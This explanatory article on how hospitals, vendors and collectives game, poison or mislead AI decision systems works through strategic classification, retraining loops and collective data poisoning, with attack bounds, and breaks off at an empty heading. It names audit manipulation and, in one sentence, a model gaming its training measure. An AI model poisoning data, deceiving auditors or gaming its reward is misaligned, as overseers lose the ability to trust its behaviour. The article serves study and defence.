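# How affected groups manipulate AI systems used for high-stakes decisions: corrupted training data, misled overseers and proposed defences

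## What can be manipulated, by whom and why

Banks, insurers and government agencies use AI systems to make or inform decisions about who gets a loan, a benefit, a payment or an inspection. Many of these systems are statistical models, in which a developer fits a formula to records of past cases and then uses it to score new ones. Affected groups, the people and organisations that stand to gain or lose from the scores, have a reason to influence them. They can change the records, including those used to fit the next version of the formula, or mislead the officials who check whether the system works.

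### A claims model and the people around it

For example, a public health insurer might receive millions of claims a year from hospitals, have too few doctors to read them, and buy a model from a software vendor. The vendor starts with several years of old claims as training data. Each claim lists the patient's age, diagnosis codes, procedures and length of stay, and carries a label, the answer the model should learn to predict. The label might be the actual cost of the patient's care, or whether the insurer accepted the claim. The vendor uses the records and labels to fit the decision rule, the formula that scores new claims, and the insurer pays according to the score. Once a year the vendor retrains the model by adding the latest claims to the training data and fitting the rule again. A regulator checks that the insurer pays the right amounts and treats hospitals and patients evenly. Any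 official, auditor or regulator with this job is an overseer.

The insurer wants to know how ill each patient was but can't observe this directly, so it uses diagnosis codes as a proxy, meaning a measurable quantity that stands in for what a decision-maker cares about. The hospital that gets the money also writes the codes.

A real case close to this example is the US Medicare Advantage programme, where private insurers are in the hospitals' position. The government pays them more for sicker enrollees, using a public formula and the diagnoses that the insurers themselves report. Some insurers report illnesses their enrollees do not have, a practice known as upcoding. *Who's Gaming the System?* (Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues, 2024) cites a cost to taxpayers of more than $12 billion a year. *Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification* (Zapzalka, Chang and colleagues,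 2025) cites an estimated $50 billion in overpayments. The two papers share most of their authors and draw on different outside estimates, so neither number deserves much weight as a precise figure.

The parties around the claims model differ in what they want and what they can manipulate. Patients want their treatment covered, but control little except how they describe their symptoms. A hospital controls thousands of records and earns money on each. The vendor wants the insurer to renew its contract, and it holds the training data, the labels and the model. *Rebirth of Distributed AI*, a review of health applications, notes that reimbursement decisions are worth billions of dollars in the United States and that many parties want to influence them. *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of attacks on eye-disease models, summarises an argument by Finlayson and colleagues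 that manipulated borderline cases in medicine are hard to expose because experts often disagree about such cases.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in 1975, at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney. Central banks had been trying to control inflation by targeting whichever measure of the money supply had tracked national income most steadily. Those relationships then broke down, especially for the measures the banks had chosen. Goodhart's law is that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when policymakers use it as a means of control. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account in Goodhart's voice on a central-banking blog, describes the remark as a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation. The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure",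 is a later rephrasing by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, as *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) notes.

Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that these statistical regularities are real but depend heavily on the institutions in place at the time of data collection. Diagnosis codes, for example, may have predicted costs well in the years when no payment depended on them.

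The psychologist Donald Campbell had a related idea in the same period, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, think he arguably came first. Campbell's law holds that the more decision-makers use a social indicator, the more "subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of Campbell's examples was police departments under pressure to solve a larger share of crimes. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to unsolved burglaries, and a researcher who studied the practice believed many of these confessions were false.

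Goodhart's law concerns a statistical relationship, which can fail without anyone being dishonest. Campbell's law concerns people under pressure and includes damage to the activity being measured. For the insurer, Goodhart's law applies when diagnosis codes stop predicting costs. Campbell's law covers that too, along with the doctor who spends the consultation looking for conditions to code and the patient who has a blood test only to support a code.

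The account in Goodhart's voice also notes that authorities that have set a target may be lenient about manipulation they have noticed, because they want to claim success. Similarly, a regulator that approved the claims model last year has some reason to overlook problems with it this year.

### Four ways a proxy fails

Manheim and Garrabrant divide the failures by mechanism. In the regressional variant, selecting for a high score also selects for error in the score, so the top-scoring patients are on average less ill than they look. In the extremal variant, a rule that fits ordinary cases fails in unusual ones, such as a 200-day hospital stay. In the causal variant, the decision-maker's own intervention breaks the link between the score and what it is meant to measure. If the insurer pays for every patient to have a scan that doctors used to order only for serious illness, having had the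 scan no longer indicates serious illness. In the adversarial variant, another party with different goals causes the failure, and can do so through any of the other mechanisms.

A proxy can fail badly even when nobody is manipulating it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang model a measure as the true goal plus an independent error and examine the highest scorers. If the errors are normally distributed, the measure loses its value very slowly. If very large errors are common enough, selecting the highest scorers can harm the goal. In that case, by their rough rule, a measure with a correlation of 0.9 to the goal is unsafe for selecting any group smaller than the top 49%. At a correlation of 0.99, the limit is about 14%.

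According to Manheim and Garrabrant, adversaries make this worse in two ways. One is the cobra effect, in which a decision-maker creates an incentive and others meet its literal terms but not its purpose. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that British authorities in India offered a bounty for dead cobras and people began breeding them. Paying hospitals by diagnosis code creates this kind of incentive.

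The other is adversarial misalignment, where a party with its own goal exploits its knowledge of how the decision-maker selects. Suppose the insurer's score is *M*<sub>R</sub> = *G*<sub>R</sub> + *X*, where *G*<sub>R</sub> is the patient's real need and *X* is something irrelevant that raises the score, such as the thickness of the paperwork. The hospital knows this and favours cases in which *M*<sub>A</sub> = *G*<sub>A</sub> × *X* is high, where *G*<sub>A</sub> is its own profit and both *G*<sub>A</sub> and *X* are measured relative to their averages. A high product can mean a profitable case with thick paperwork or an unprofitable one with thin paperwork, so across all claims the hospital's choice gains it nothing. But the insurer pays claims with high scores, which tend to have thick paperwork, so its selection removes the unprofitable cases and leaves the profitable ones.

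Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, extended the scheme to settings with several parties. Two of the five failure modes there, accidental steering and coordination failure, need no ill intent. The other three apply directly to the claims model:

- Adversarial misalignment appears again, now as a general exploitation of gaps in the victim's picture of its opponents. Manheim's real case is Enron, which could time maintenance on power plants and lines to move electricity prices, because the market set prices by a known formula. He notes that this was legal.
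- Input spoofing means putting false evidence into the data from which a system learns, and input filtering means holding true evidence back. A business can post fake reviews, or it can discourage its unhappy customers from posting any. A hospital that never submits its most embarrassing claims is filtering.
- Goal co-option requires control over the machinery. Someone who runs or can break into the victim's system changes its objective, its stored labels or its output. In the claims example the vendor is the party best placed to do this.

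### Gaming, poisoning and misleading the overseer

Gaming means changing a proxy to get a better decision without changing the quality the proxy is meant to measure. For example, a hospital might add a malnutrition code to the record of a patient who ate badly for two days, which raises the claim's score and the hospital's payment. The decision rule does not change, and the effect ends with that claim.

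Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data to change what a model learns. For example, a vendor poisons the data if it relabels a few thousand disputed claims as valid before the next retraining. This affects every hospital and patient the new rule scores, and the altered claims need not include the poisoner's own. Security researchers classify attacks by when they occur. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models*, a review for radiologists, distinguishes poisoning, which acts on the training data, from evasion, which acts on the inputs of a finished model.

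An overseer can be misled without any change to the records or the rule. The vendor might give the regulator a hand-picked sample of claims, or run a better version of the model for the test. Computer scientists who study audits use the term "audit manipulation" for giving an auditor answers or data that differ from what ordinary users get. As a result, the official believes something false about the system and a bad rule stays in use.

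### How retraining turns gaming into poisoning

The first two acts are connected by the retraining loop, in which records of past decisions become training data for the next version of the model. Suppose, using invented numbers, that when hospitals code honestly, patients with the malnutrition code cost $4,000 more to treat than similar patients without it, and the insurer pays hospitals that much extra. One year 1,000 patients are truly malnourished, and hospitals add the code to another 1,000 who are not. Auditors examine 1% of the coded claims, 20 in all, and catch about ten false ones. The other 990 false records go into the next training set. The 1% audit rate is realistic for a large agency. The US tax authority audits between 0.5% and 1.1% of individual returns a year, according to *Beyond Ads* (Henderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), a survey of learning algorithms in public administration.

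The effect of retraining depends on the label. If the label is the cost of care, the code is now associated with only about $2,000 of extra cost, because half the patients who carry it were never malnourished. The retrained rule therefore pays $2,000. Hospitals with real malnutrition cases lose half their supplement, while those that cheat still collect an unearned $2,000 and have a reason to add the code more often. If the label is whether the insurer accepted the claim, the 990 false claims count as confirmed valid claims, and the new rule is more likely to accept others like them.

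*Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents* (2024) examines a version of the retraining loop in which the model itself labels the new records. If the model wrongly accepts someone, the next round of training treats that decision as correct, and no human checks the label first.

Strictly, poisoning is deliberate. A hospital chain poisons the data if it knows the retraining schedule and codes its patients to influence next year's rule. A hospital that codes its patients only to get a bigger payment this year has the same effect without intending to, and the two sets of records could be identical.

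### Honest improvement, accident and deceptive models

Some people respond to a decision rule in the way the decision-maker hoped. For example, a private insurer in Medicare Advantage can send nurses to its high-risk enrollees and keep them out of hospital. Researchers distinguish this from gaming by whether the true outcome changed along with the record. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) describes gaming as a change in a person's features that does not change the true label.

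Zapzalka and colleagues estimate how many of a hospital's diagnosis codes are false by measuring consequences that only a real illness would have, such as later costs. Suppose malnutrition adds $4,000 to later costs in data from a setting where nobody had a reason to lie. If the malnutrition code adds only $3,000 among one hospital's patients, roughly a quarter of that hospital's malnutrition codes are false. This estimate requires a trustworthy comparison dataset, an illness that costs the same in both settings, and no hidden differences between coded and uncoded patients.

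It also catches only false records. A hospital that performs a pointless test and reports it truthfully is still gaming the rule, and the insurer may not know beforehand which changes are pointless. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) considers a decision-maker with this uncertainty. When people change a feature to score better under the rule, the decision-maker can observe whether outcomes change too, and so learn which features matter.

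Errors can look much like manipulation even when nobody is trying to deceive anyone. Public agencies often take their labels from inspectors and auditors. Henderson and colleagues cite evidence that two health inspectors could give the same restaurant drastically different scores. A model trained on such labels may send more inspections to the districts with the strictest inspectors. Manheim describes a similar loop in policing, where a prediction of more crime brings more police, who find more crime, which then enters the training data.

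In the claims example, hospitals, patients or the vendor manipulate the AI model. Deception by the model itself is a separate subject, though the vocabulary overlaps. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses "adversarial Goodhart" for a model that manipulates the measure developers train it against.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Theory can prove that an attack or a defence works, or must fail, under stated assumptions, but it cannot show how often those assumptions hold. Small changes to the assumptions can also change the result. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, dropped the earlier assumption that a measure's error is independent of the goal, and constructed a case in which the goal suffers faster when extreme errors are rarer, the reverse of the earlier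 pattern. They also state that their analysis includes no malicious player. Models that do include one often assume that each person's cost of cheating is known, or that it is the same for everyone. Chang and colleagues object that penalties for upcoding in Medicare are so rare that nobody can say what the cost is.

In a laboratory test, the researchers alter the data themselves, so they know which records are false and can measure the effect. They also decide how much the attacker knows and can alter. If falsifying 1% of the records ruins a model in such a test, that does not show that any hospital could get that proportion of false records past the insurer's checks, or would want to.

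Field studies examine cases where real money is at stake and people have real motives to cheat, but they usually lack reliable records of who did. Chang and colleagues had no labels for fraud, and they note that audits often overlook it. Raw reporting rates can mislead. In their worked example, the insurer more willing to cheat reports a diagnosis for 10% of its enrollees, while the more honest one reports it for about 14% because its enrollees are sicker. Under their assumptions, the data can be used to rank insurers by willingness to cheat, but not to measure how willing any one insurer is.

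A case report, such as a court judgment or an investigator's findings, can establish that a particular organisation did a particular thing, and sometimes who ordered it and why. Case reports are poor evidence of how often manipulation happens, because they cover only the cases that somebody caught. Legal analysis can establish what a party may do, what it must disclose and what an overseer can legally demand. For example, it can show that a statute entitles the regulator to the vendor's training data, but not whether the regulator ever asks for the data or has staff able to spot the relabelled claims.

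## Formal models of people gaming a decision rule

An insurer that expects hospitals to game its claims model can try to predict their response and choose a rule that will still be accurate after they adapt. Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. They look for a strategy-robust rule, which is fitted in advance to the way people will respond to it. In the simplest versions, which take only a few lines of algebra to solve, gaming reduces accuracy a little when everyone is equally good at it and a lot when some people are much better at it than others.

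### A game in which the decision-maker moves first

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gave the problem its standard form. Its opening example is a school that wants to use the number of books in the parents' home when admitting pupils, because that number predicts success at school. Once parents know this, they can raise the number by buying books that nobody reads.

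The model is a game between a decision-maker, Jury, and an applicant, Contestant. Jury publishes a rule *f* that labels every possible record +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). Contestant has a true record *x*, sees the rule, and may present another record *y* at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*). Contestant's payoff is *f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*). Jury's payoff is the share of people who get the label that their true record deserves. Economists call this a Stackelberg game because one player commits to a move before the other responds.

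Going from rejection to acceptance raises Contestant's payoff by 2, from −1 to +1. In the best response, applicants whom the rule already accepts therefore change nothing. Rejected applicants switch to the lowest-cost acceptable record if that cost is less than 2, and otherwise stay as they are.

In the school example, suppose a place is worth slightly more than $1,000 to every family and a book costs $50, so each family will buy up to 20 books to get in. The school wants children from homes that had at least 50 books to begin with. A published cut-off of 50 admits every home that started with at least 30, while a published cut-off of 70 admits exactly the homes that started with at least 50.

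### When the decision-maker can compute a good rule

Raising the cut-off works for books because the cost of gaming has a simple form. Hardt and colleagues call a cost separable if *c*(*x*, *y*) = max{0, *c*<sub>2</sub>(*y*) − *c*<sub>1</sub>(*x*)}, which means that Contestant's cost of changing record *x* to record *y* is a value for *y* minus a value for *x*, or zero if the difference is negative. If Jury accepts one record, anyone who finds it worthwhile to change to that record gets in, so Jury loses nothing by also accepting every record with an equal or higher *c*<sub>2</sub>. The best rule is therefore a cut-off on *c*<sub>2</sub>, and Jury only has to find one number. The algorithm tries the relevant cut-offs on a sample of labelled cases and keeps the one with the fewest errors after people respond. Its result is close to the best that any published rule could achieve, though even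 that may be poor if *c*<sub>2</sub> has little to do with quality.

For general costs the problem is much harder. Hardt and colleagues proved that finding a rule very close to the best one is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. This holds even if Jury knows everyone's correct label and the costs behave like ordinary distances. In an intermediate case, where the cost is the smallest of *k* separable costs, the algorithm's running time grows exponentially with *k*. The hardness result concerns the worst case and very fine precision, so it doesn't show that a bank with ordinary data will fail to find a decent rule.

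*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) raises a more practical objection to separable costs. They imply that, for any two records, moving in at least one direction is free. This is plausible for books, which anyone can throw away, but less so for a hospital that swaps a heart code for a kidney code, which takes work and carries some risk in both directions.

Hardt and colleagues also tested their method on 7,076 reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They roughly rated how hard it would be for a spammer to change each of 15 features. Adding words is easy, for example, but removing a web link is hard because the link is often the point of the message. They then deliberately gave the algorithm the wrong ratings. It still beat a support vector machine, a standard classifier that ignores gaming, even when spammers gamed only a little. The researchers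 calculated the spammers' responses from their own formula for this difficulty rather than observing real spammers. The test therefore shows that the method tolerates some error in the ratings, but not whether real spammers behave this way.

### The linear case

Many scores are weighted sums. Let *x* be a person's true record, written as a list of numbers, and let *b* be the list of weights, so that the score is *b*·*x* plus a constant. Suppose that presenting *x*′ in place of *x* costs

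½(*x*′ − *x*)ᵀ*C*(*x*′ − *x*),

where *C* is a symmetric matrix under which every change costs something. Its diagonal entries describe how quickly the cost of changing each item rises. The other entries describe how changing one item affects the cost of changing another. The person picks *x*′ to make *b*·*x*′ minus this cost as large as possible. At the maximum, the derivative is zero:

*b* − *C*(*x*′ − *x*) = 0, so *x*′ = *x* + *C*⁻¹*b*.

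If the items don't interact, item *j* moves by *b*<sub>j</sub>/*c*<sub>j</sub>, its weight divided by its cost. If they do, an item can move even when the rule gives it zero weight. For example, suppose the two items are malnutrition codes and dietician visits. Each makes the other easier to justify, so let *C* have 2s on the diagonal and −1s elsewhere. If the rule puts weight 1 on the codes and 0 on the visits, the codes rise by 2/3 and the visits by 1/3.

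The shift *C*⁻¹*b* does not depend on a person's true record *x*. If everyone has the same costs, everyone's score therefore rises by the same amount, *b*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*b*, and the decision-maker can subtract that amount from the intercept. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) derived this in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* for items that don't interact. The corrected rule predicts as well as it would if nobody gamed.

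People still put effort into gaming the rule, even though it gains them nothing overall, because anyone who stopped would look worse than they are. Hennessy and Goodhart show that a statistician who cares only about accuracy, and so has no reason to count this waste, will shrink the weights less than a planner who does count it. They also find that averaging two different models reduces the waste, by as much as half if the models use entirely different items.

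Subtracting a constant is not enough if the difficulty of manipulating a figure depends on the percentage change. This may be true of company accounts, where adding $1 million is easier for a large firm than for a small one. The weights must then shrink too. Hennessy and Goodhart propose a general method for such cases. For each candidate rule, the statistician calculates how the people in the old, honest data would have responded to it, alters their records accordingly, and measures the error on the altered records. The statistician then chooses the rule with the smallest error.

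### A worked example with unequal gamers

Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, analyse a model in which people differ in their ability to game. Each person has a natural behaviour *x*, which is also the true quality the decision-maker wants to know, and a gaming ability *g*. Under a rule with weight *b*, the person shows *x* + *bg*. In the simplest case, *x* and *g* are independent and each has variance 1.

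The rule multiplies what it sees by *b*, which gives *bx* + *b*²*g*, and the intercept absorbs average gaming. The prediction then misses the true quality by (1 − *b*)*x* − *b*²*g*, with both variables measured from their averages. Squaring and averaging gives the mean squared error:

(1 − *b*)² + *b*⁴.

The first term is the error from giving too little weight to real differences between people, and the second is the error from rewarding skill at gaming.

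| Rule | Weight *b* | Error from real differences | Error from gaming | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the data | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Naive rule, fitted to honest data | 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Repeated retraining | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Best weight committed to in advance | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.29 |

The naive decision-maker sees that behaviour matches quality perfectly in the old data and uses a weight of 1. Once people respond to the rule, it does no better than giving everyone the average score.

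A decision-maker who retrains will do better. When the current weight is *b*, regressing true quality on the data people show gives a new weight of 1/(1 + *b*²). Starting from a weight of 1, retraining gives 0.50, 0.80, 0.61, 0.73 and 0.65, and the weight eventually settles at 0.68. The rule with weight 0.61 is more accurate than the one with weight 0.68, but a decision-maker following the procedure would have no reason to stop there.

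The error formula reaches its minimum at a weight of 0.59. Keeping this weight takes discipline, because a higher weight, 0.74, always looks better on the data collected under it. If the decision-maker switches to 0.74, the error is 0.26 while people keep behaving as before, but it rises to 0.37 once they respond to the new weight.

All of this damage comes from differences in gaming ability, *g*. If everyone had the same *g*, the intercept would absorb the gaming, and the naive weight of 1 would give zero error. When abilities differ, a high score could come from a good applicant or from one who is skilled at gaming, and the decision-maker can't tell which.

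### The case for underusing data

Frankel and Kartik prove that the best weight fixed in advance is below the one on which retraining settles, if the latter is positive. Retraining settles on the weight that best fits the current data, so lowering it slightly barely worsens the fit. But the lower weight reduces gaming, which makes the data more informative, and this gain outweighs the small loss of fit.

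In the example, the gain in accuracy is modest, with error falling from 0.32 to 0.29. The gain can be far larger if the people with the lowest true quality are the best at gaming. Frankel and Kartik suggest this may be true of online sellers, since those who buy fake reviews may also cut corners on their products. In the most extreme version, retraining leads to an almost worthless rule, while the best committed rule is almost perfect.

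The advice can reverse if the decision-maker also values the ability to game. A college might want students who are good at studying for tests, because they will face more tests later. With independent traits and the example's other settings, Frankel and Kartik's formula gives test scores more weight than retraining would if gaming ability makes up more than about 38% of what the college wants to measure.

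*Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction*, by Gamba and Hennesy, models a lender that sets interest rates by predicted repayment. Each borrower can inflate one number by a fixed amount, at a cost only the borrower knows. If the number is a weak predictor, the lender should lower its weight so that few borrowers inflate it. With a strong predictor, the lender can do better by raising the weight until almost everyone inflates the number, and then lowering the intercept. In both cases the lender is trying to make borrowers behave alike. The second policy disadvantages borrowers who report honestly, because the lender assumes that everyone has inflated the number.

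In Gamba and Hennesy's simulations, committing in advance made almost no difference when borrowers could inflate the number by any amount at a smoothly rising cost. The lender's best policy therefore depends on how borrowers game the number, which the lender may not know.

### When retraining settles

Gaming is one of several ways a prediction can change the data later used to test it. In another, a bank that thinks a borrower is risky charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) presents a general theory of these effects that includes strategic classification as a special case.

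*D*(*θ*) denotes the data that result from using a model with settings *θ*. A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data it produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower error when each is tested on the data it would produce. In the worked example, 0.68 is stable and 0.59 is optimal.

The optimal rule sometimes puts more weight on the data. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a biased coin's chance of heads depends on a feature, with strength *μ*, and on the prediction itself, with strength *ε*. The stable weight is *μ*/(1 − *ε*) and the optimal weight is *μ*/(1 − 2*ε*). If both strengths are 0.2, the weights are 0.25 and 0.33. Here a more extreme prediction moves the outcome towards it, so the decision-maker should use the feature more. Underusing data is a remedy for gaming, but it can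 be the wrong response to other kinds of feedback.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a stable model if the error measure is smooth, if it curves upwards strongly enough to have one clear minimum, and if a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. Under closely related conditions, the stable model is also near the optimal one. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the same three conditions and notes that, in practice, developers stop retraining when the updates become small enough.

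In the worked example, the weight starts to swing from one retraining to the next once the variance in gaming ability exceeds 4. With a variance of 9 instead of 1, it ends up alternating between 0.87 and 0.13. When the weight is high, people game the rule heavily, so the next rule gives the data very little weight. People then stop gaming, the data look reliable again, and the weight goes back up. In the high-weight rounds the error is about 5.2, five times what it would be if the rule ignored the data altogether.

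*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining converges for a broader class of problems when it uses data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one. Pooling data from all past rounds would also reduce the swings in the example.

According to *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), earlier analysis did not cover strong feedback, but Farina and Perdomo showed in 2026 that a large family of continual learning methods reaches a form of stability however people respond. The stable result is a random mixture of all the models used so far, and getting close to it can take very many deployments. That might suit a website that updates its model every hour, but an insurer that retrains once a year would wait decades.

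### The burden on honest people

The school with the cut-off of 70 books makes no errors, but only because families with 50 to 69 books buy enough to reach 70. A family with 50 books must spend $1,000 to get a place its child already deserved. If it refuses to buy the extra books, the school turns its child away.

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, showed that stricter cut-offs of this kind benefit the institution at the expense of the people it judges. They measure this harm by the social burden. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) defines that burden as the least effort a qualified person would need to be accepted, whether or not they make it. In the school example, the burden is $1,000 for a family with 50 books and nothing for a family with 70.

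Unequal wealth makes the burden worse and brings back the errors. Suppose a rich family will spend up to $2,000 on books and a poor one only $500. With the cut-off still at 70, the school admits rich families that started with 30 books and rejects poor ones that started with 59.

Frankel and Kartik's remedy affects honest people differently, because it makes gaming less profitable for everyone. If the cost of gaming is quadratic, as in one of their justifications for the model, lowering the weight from the retrained value of 0.68 to 0.59 cuts the total cost of gaming by about a quarter. The remedy disadvantages the best applicants, because it pulls their scores closer to the average. A decision-maker who measures only accuracy has no reason to notice what either defence does to applicants.

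### Rules that reward real improvement

Milli and colleagues' result applies where changing one's record has no effect on the true outcome, as with unread books. If a change also makes a borrower more likely to repay a loan, the effort is not wasted. A bank could therefore use only causal features, meaning those that affect repayment. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a higher income may help someone repay a loan, while education may predict repayment only because social background affects both.

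Góis and colleagues prove that a rule based on causal features can make no errors once people have adapted. The proof requires that hidden factors matter only within a limited range of the causal features, that more of a causal feature (or less, if it is harmful) never makes the outcome worse, and that everyone can make enough effort to leave that range. By design, the rule rejects some people who would have repaid, and they respond by raising their incomes to a level at which repayment is certain. The rule also stays accurate if people later become willing to make more effort, whereas a rule fitted to one level of gaming may not. When the conditions fail, the bank faces a trade-off, because ignoring education also discards some useful information.

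They also dispute that defending against gaming must harm applicants. Someone who games the rule to get a loan they can't repay will suffer for it later, so applicants may be better off in the long run with a bank that anticipates their behaviour. The tests used synthetic data, so the evidence for this is still theoretical.

The bank also has to know which features are causal. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, proved that any procedure for designing rules that encourage improvement must solve a non-trivial causal inference problem. Lying adds a further difficulty. Góis and colleagues treat a change in income as real, but an applicant who forges a payslip changes only the record. In the claims model, the insurer pays by diagnosis codes, which describe an illness without causing it, so a rule restricted to causes would be able to use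 little of the current record.

### Random decisions

A decision-maker can also blur the cut-off by accepting people with a probability that rises gradually with their score. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* extends the game to such rules, and the school example shows why they can help. Suppose the chance of admission rises steadily from zero at 35 books to certainty at 65. Each extra book adds one thirtieth to the chance, which is worth about $33 to a family that values a place at $1,000. A book costs $50, so such a family buys none. The school doesn't need to know exactly how much each family would spend, because the rule deters everyone who values a place at less than $1,500.

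The drawback is that many decisions depend on chance. A child from a home with 50 books has only an even chance of admission, and two identical children can get different decisions. A school might defend this as a lottery for places, but an insurer would find it harder to explain to a patient why it had refused a valid claim at random.

### Known costs, full information and a single decision-maker

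Most of these models assume that the decision-maker knows what gaming costs. This is their weakest assumption, and Chang and colleagues dispute it for Medicare. Hardt and colleagues' spam test is somewhat reassuring because their algorithm did well even with cost estimates that pointed about 23 degrees away from the true direction. Perdomo and colleagues avoid the cost function and assume only a limit on how strongly the data respond to the decision rule. That assumption also needs evidence, which is hard to get without deploying several rules. Researchers can also estimate the costs from people's behaviour, as economists did in a field experiment in Kenya.

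The models also usually assume that the affected group knows the full rule. Real applicants seldom see the formula, and a vendor may hope that secrecy will protect it. Hardt and colleagues reply that information leaks and that outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions. An applicant can also imitate someone the bank accepted. People who learn this way will respond more slowly and less precisely than the models predict, so a rule that looks safe in its first year may be gamed later.

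Secrecy can make it harder for a decision-maker to commit to using less data. Rajan and Xiong (2024), in *Data Regulation in Credit Markets*, model a lender that can collect more or less data on borrowers. If borrowers can see how much it collects, the lender limits itself even when extra data are free, because collecting more leads to more manipulation. If they can't see, it tends to use everything, because a promise to use less influences borrowers' behaviour only if they can check it.

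Competition also undermines the promise. Frankel and Kartik note that a bank that underuses credit data is at a disadvantage to rivals that use it fully. One small bank that gives the data less weight barely reduces gaming by borrowers, so it loses useful information and gets almost none of the benefit. By the same reasoning, colleges that compete for students will rely too heavily on test scores, and admissions will be less accurate than if the colleges could agree to rely on them less. A public agency that sets its own payment rule has no such rivals, so it is better placed to commit.

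Hardt and colleagues, like Hennessy and Goodhart, fit their rules to honest records with correct labels, and this is the assumption that matters most for the retraining loop. In the worked example, people game the records used for retraining, but the weight still falls when gaming rises because the decision-maker learns everyone's true quality at the end of each round. The weight may not fall if the labels are the insurer's own past acceptances. In these models, each person also acts alone and takes the rule as given, so nobody tries to influence the next version of the rule.

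## Formal models of groups changing the training data

A single patient among millions can't change an insurer's next decision rule, so models of gaming can reasonably treat the rule as fixed. This assumption is less reasonable for a hospital chain that submits 1% of all claims, or for independent hospitals that agree to code their claims in the same way. Some researchers calculate how far such a group can steer a model by altering its own share of the training data, and a very small share can be enough. Others design estimation methods that give data providers no reason to lie, but the guarantees fail when most providers want to push the estimate in the same direction.

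### How a collective plants a signal

*Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard formal model of a collective, a group whose members coordinate changes to their data to influence a machine-learning model. The researchers had gig workers in mind and don't regard the members as attackers, because they pursue legitimate interests. The coordinated changes are still technically data poisoning, and the same mathematics applies to hospitals that want to be overpaid.

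In the model, a firm trains a classifier to assign one of several labels to each record. The collective chooses a target label and a signal, which is a change anyone can make to a record. In the claims example, the signal might be an unusual but harmless phrase in the clinical notes, and the target label might be "accept". Members add the signal to their records and set the labels to the target, and the firm trains on these records mixed with everyone else's. The collective's success, *S*, is the proportion of the whole population who would get the target label if they added the signal to their records.

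Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues proved a lower bound on this success. As Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Sync or Sink*, restate it, the bound is

*S*(*α*) ≥ 1 − [(1 − *α*)/*α*] × *ξ* × [(1 − *ε*)*Δ* + *ε*]/(1 − 2*ε*).

- *α* is the collective's share of the training data.
- *ξ* is the share of ordinary records that already carry the signal.
- *Δ* measures how strongly ordinary records with the signal point to some other label. It is 0 if the target is already the most common label for every kind of record with the signal. It is 1 if, for some kind, every ordinary record has the same other label.
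- *ε* measures how far the classifier is from the best possible one, which predicts the most common label for each kind of record. For that classifier, *ε* is 0.

Hardt and colleagues revised the paper in 2024 to correct how the bound depends on *ε*. The correction makes no difference when *ε* is 0, as in the examples below.

If the signal appears in 0.1% of ordinary records and *Δ* takes its worst-case value of 1, the bound becomes 1 − 0.001 × (1 − *α*)/*α*.

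| Collective's share of the data | Guaranteed success |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.2% | 50.1% |
| 0.5% | 80.1% |
| 1% | 90.1% |
| 5% | 98.1% |

These figures come from counting records. In a training set of one million, a 1% collective has 10,000 records. Of the other 990,000, 990 carry the signal, and in the worst case all of them are labelled "reject". Records with the signal differ in other ways, such as the patient's age, and the classifier gives each kind of record its most common label. Each of the 990 can cancel at most one of the collective's records, so the classifier gives the target label to at least 9,010 of the 10,000. The model assumes that members are a random sample of the population, so about the same proportion of everyone else would succeed too if they used the signal.

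A 0.1% collective has 1,000 records against 999 opposing ones, which could cancel all but one of them. The theorem then guarantees almost nothing, although the collective might still succeed. If adding the signal made all the records identical, 1,000 would be labelled "accept" and 999 "reject", and the classifier would accept everyone who used the signal.

The guarantee depends on the collective's size relative to the number of ordinary records with the signal. If the signal were ten times rarer, the 0.1% collective would get the 90% guarantee.

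### When members can't change the labels

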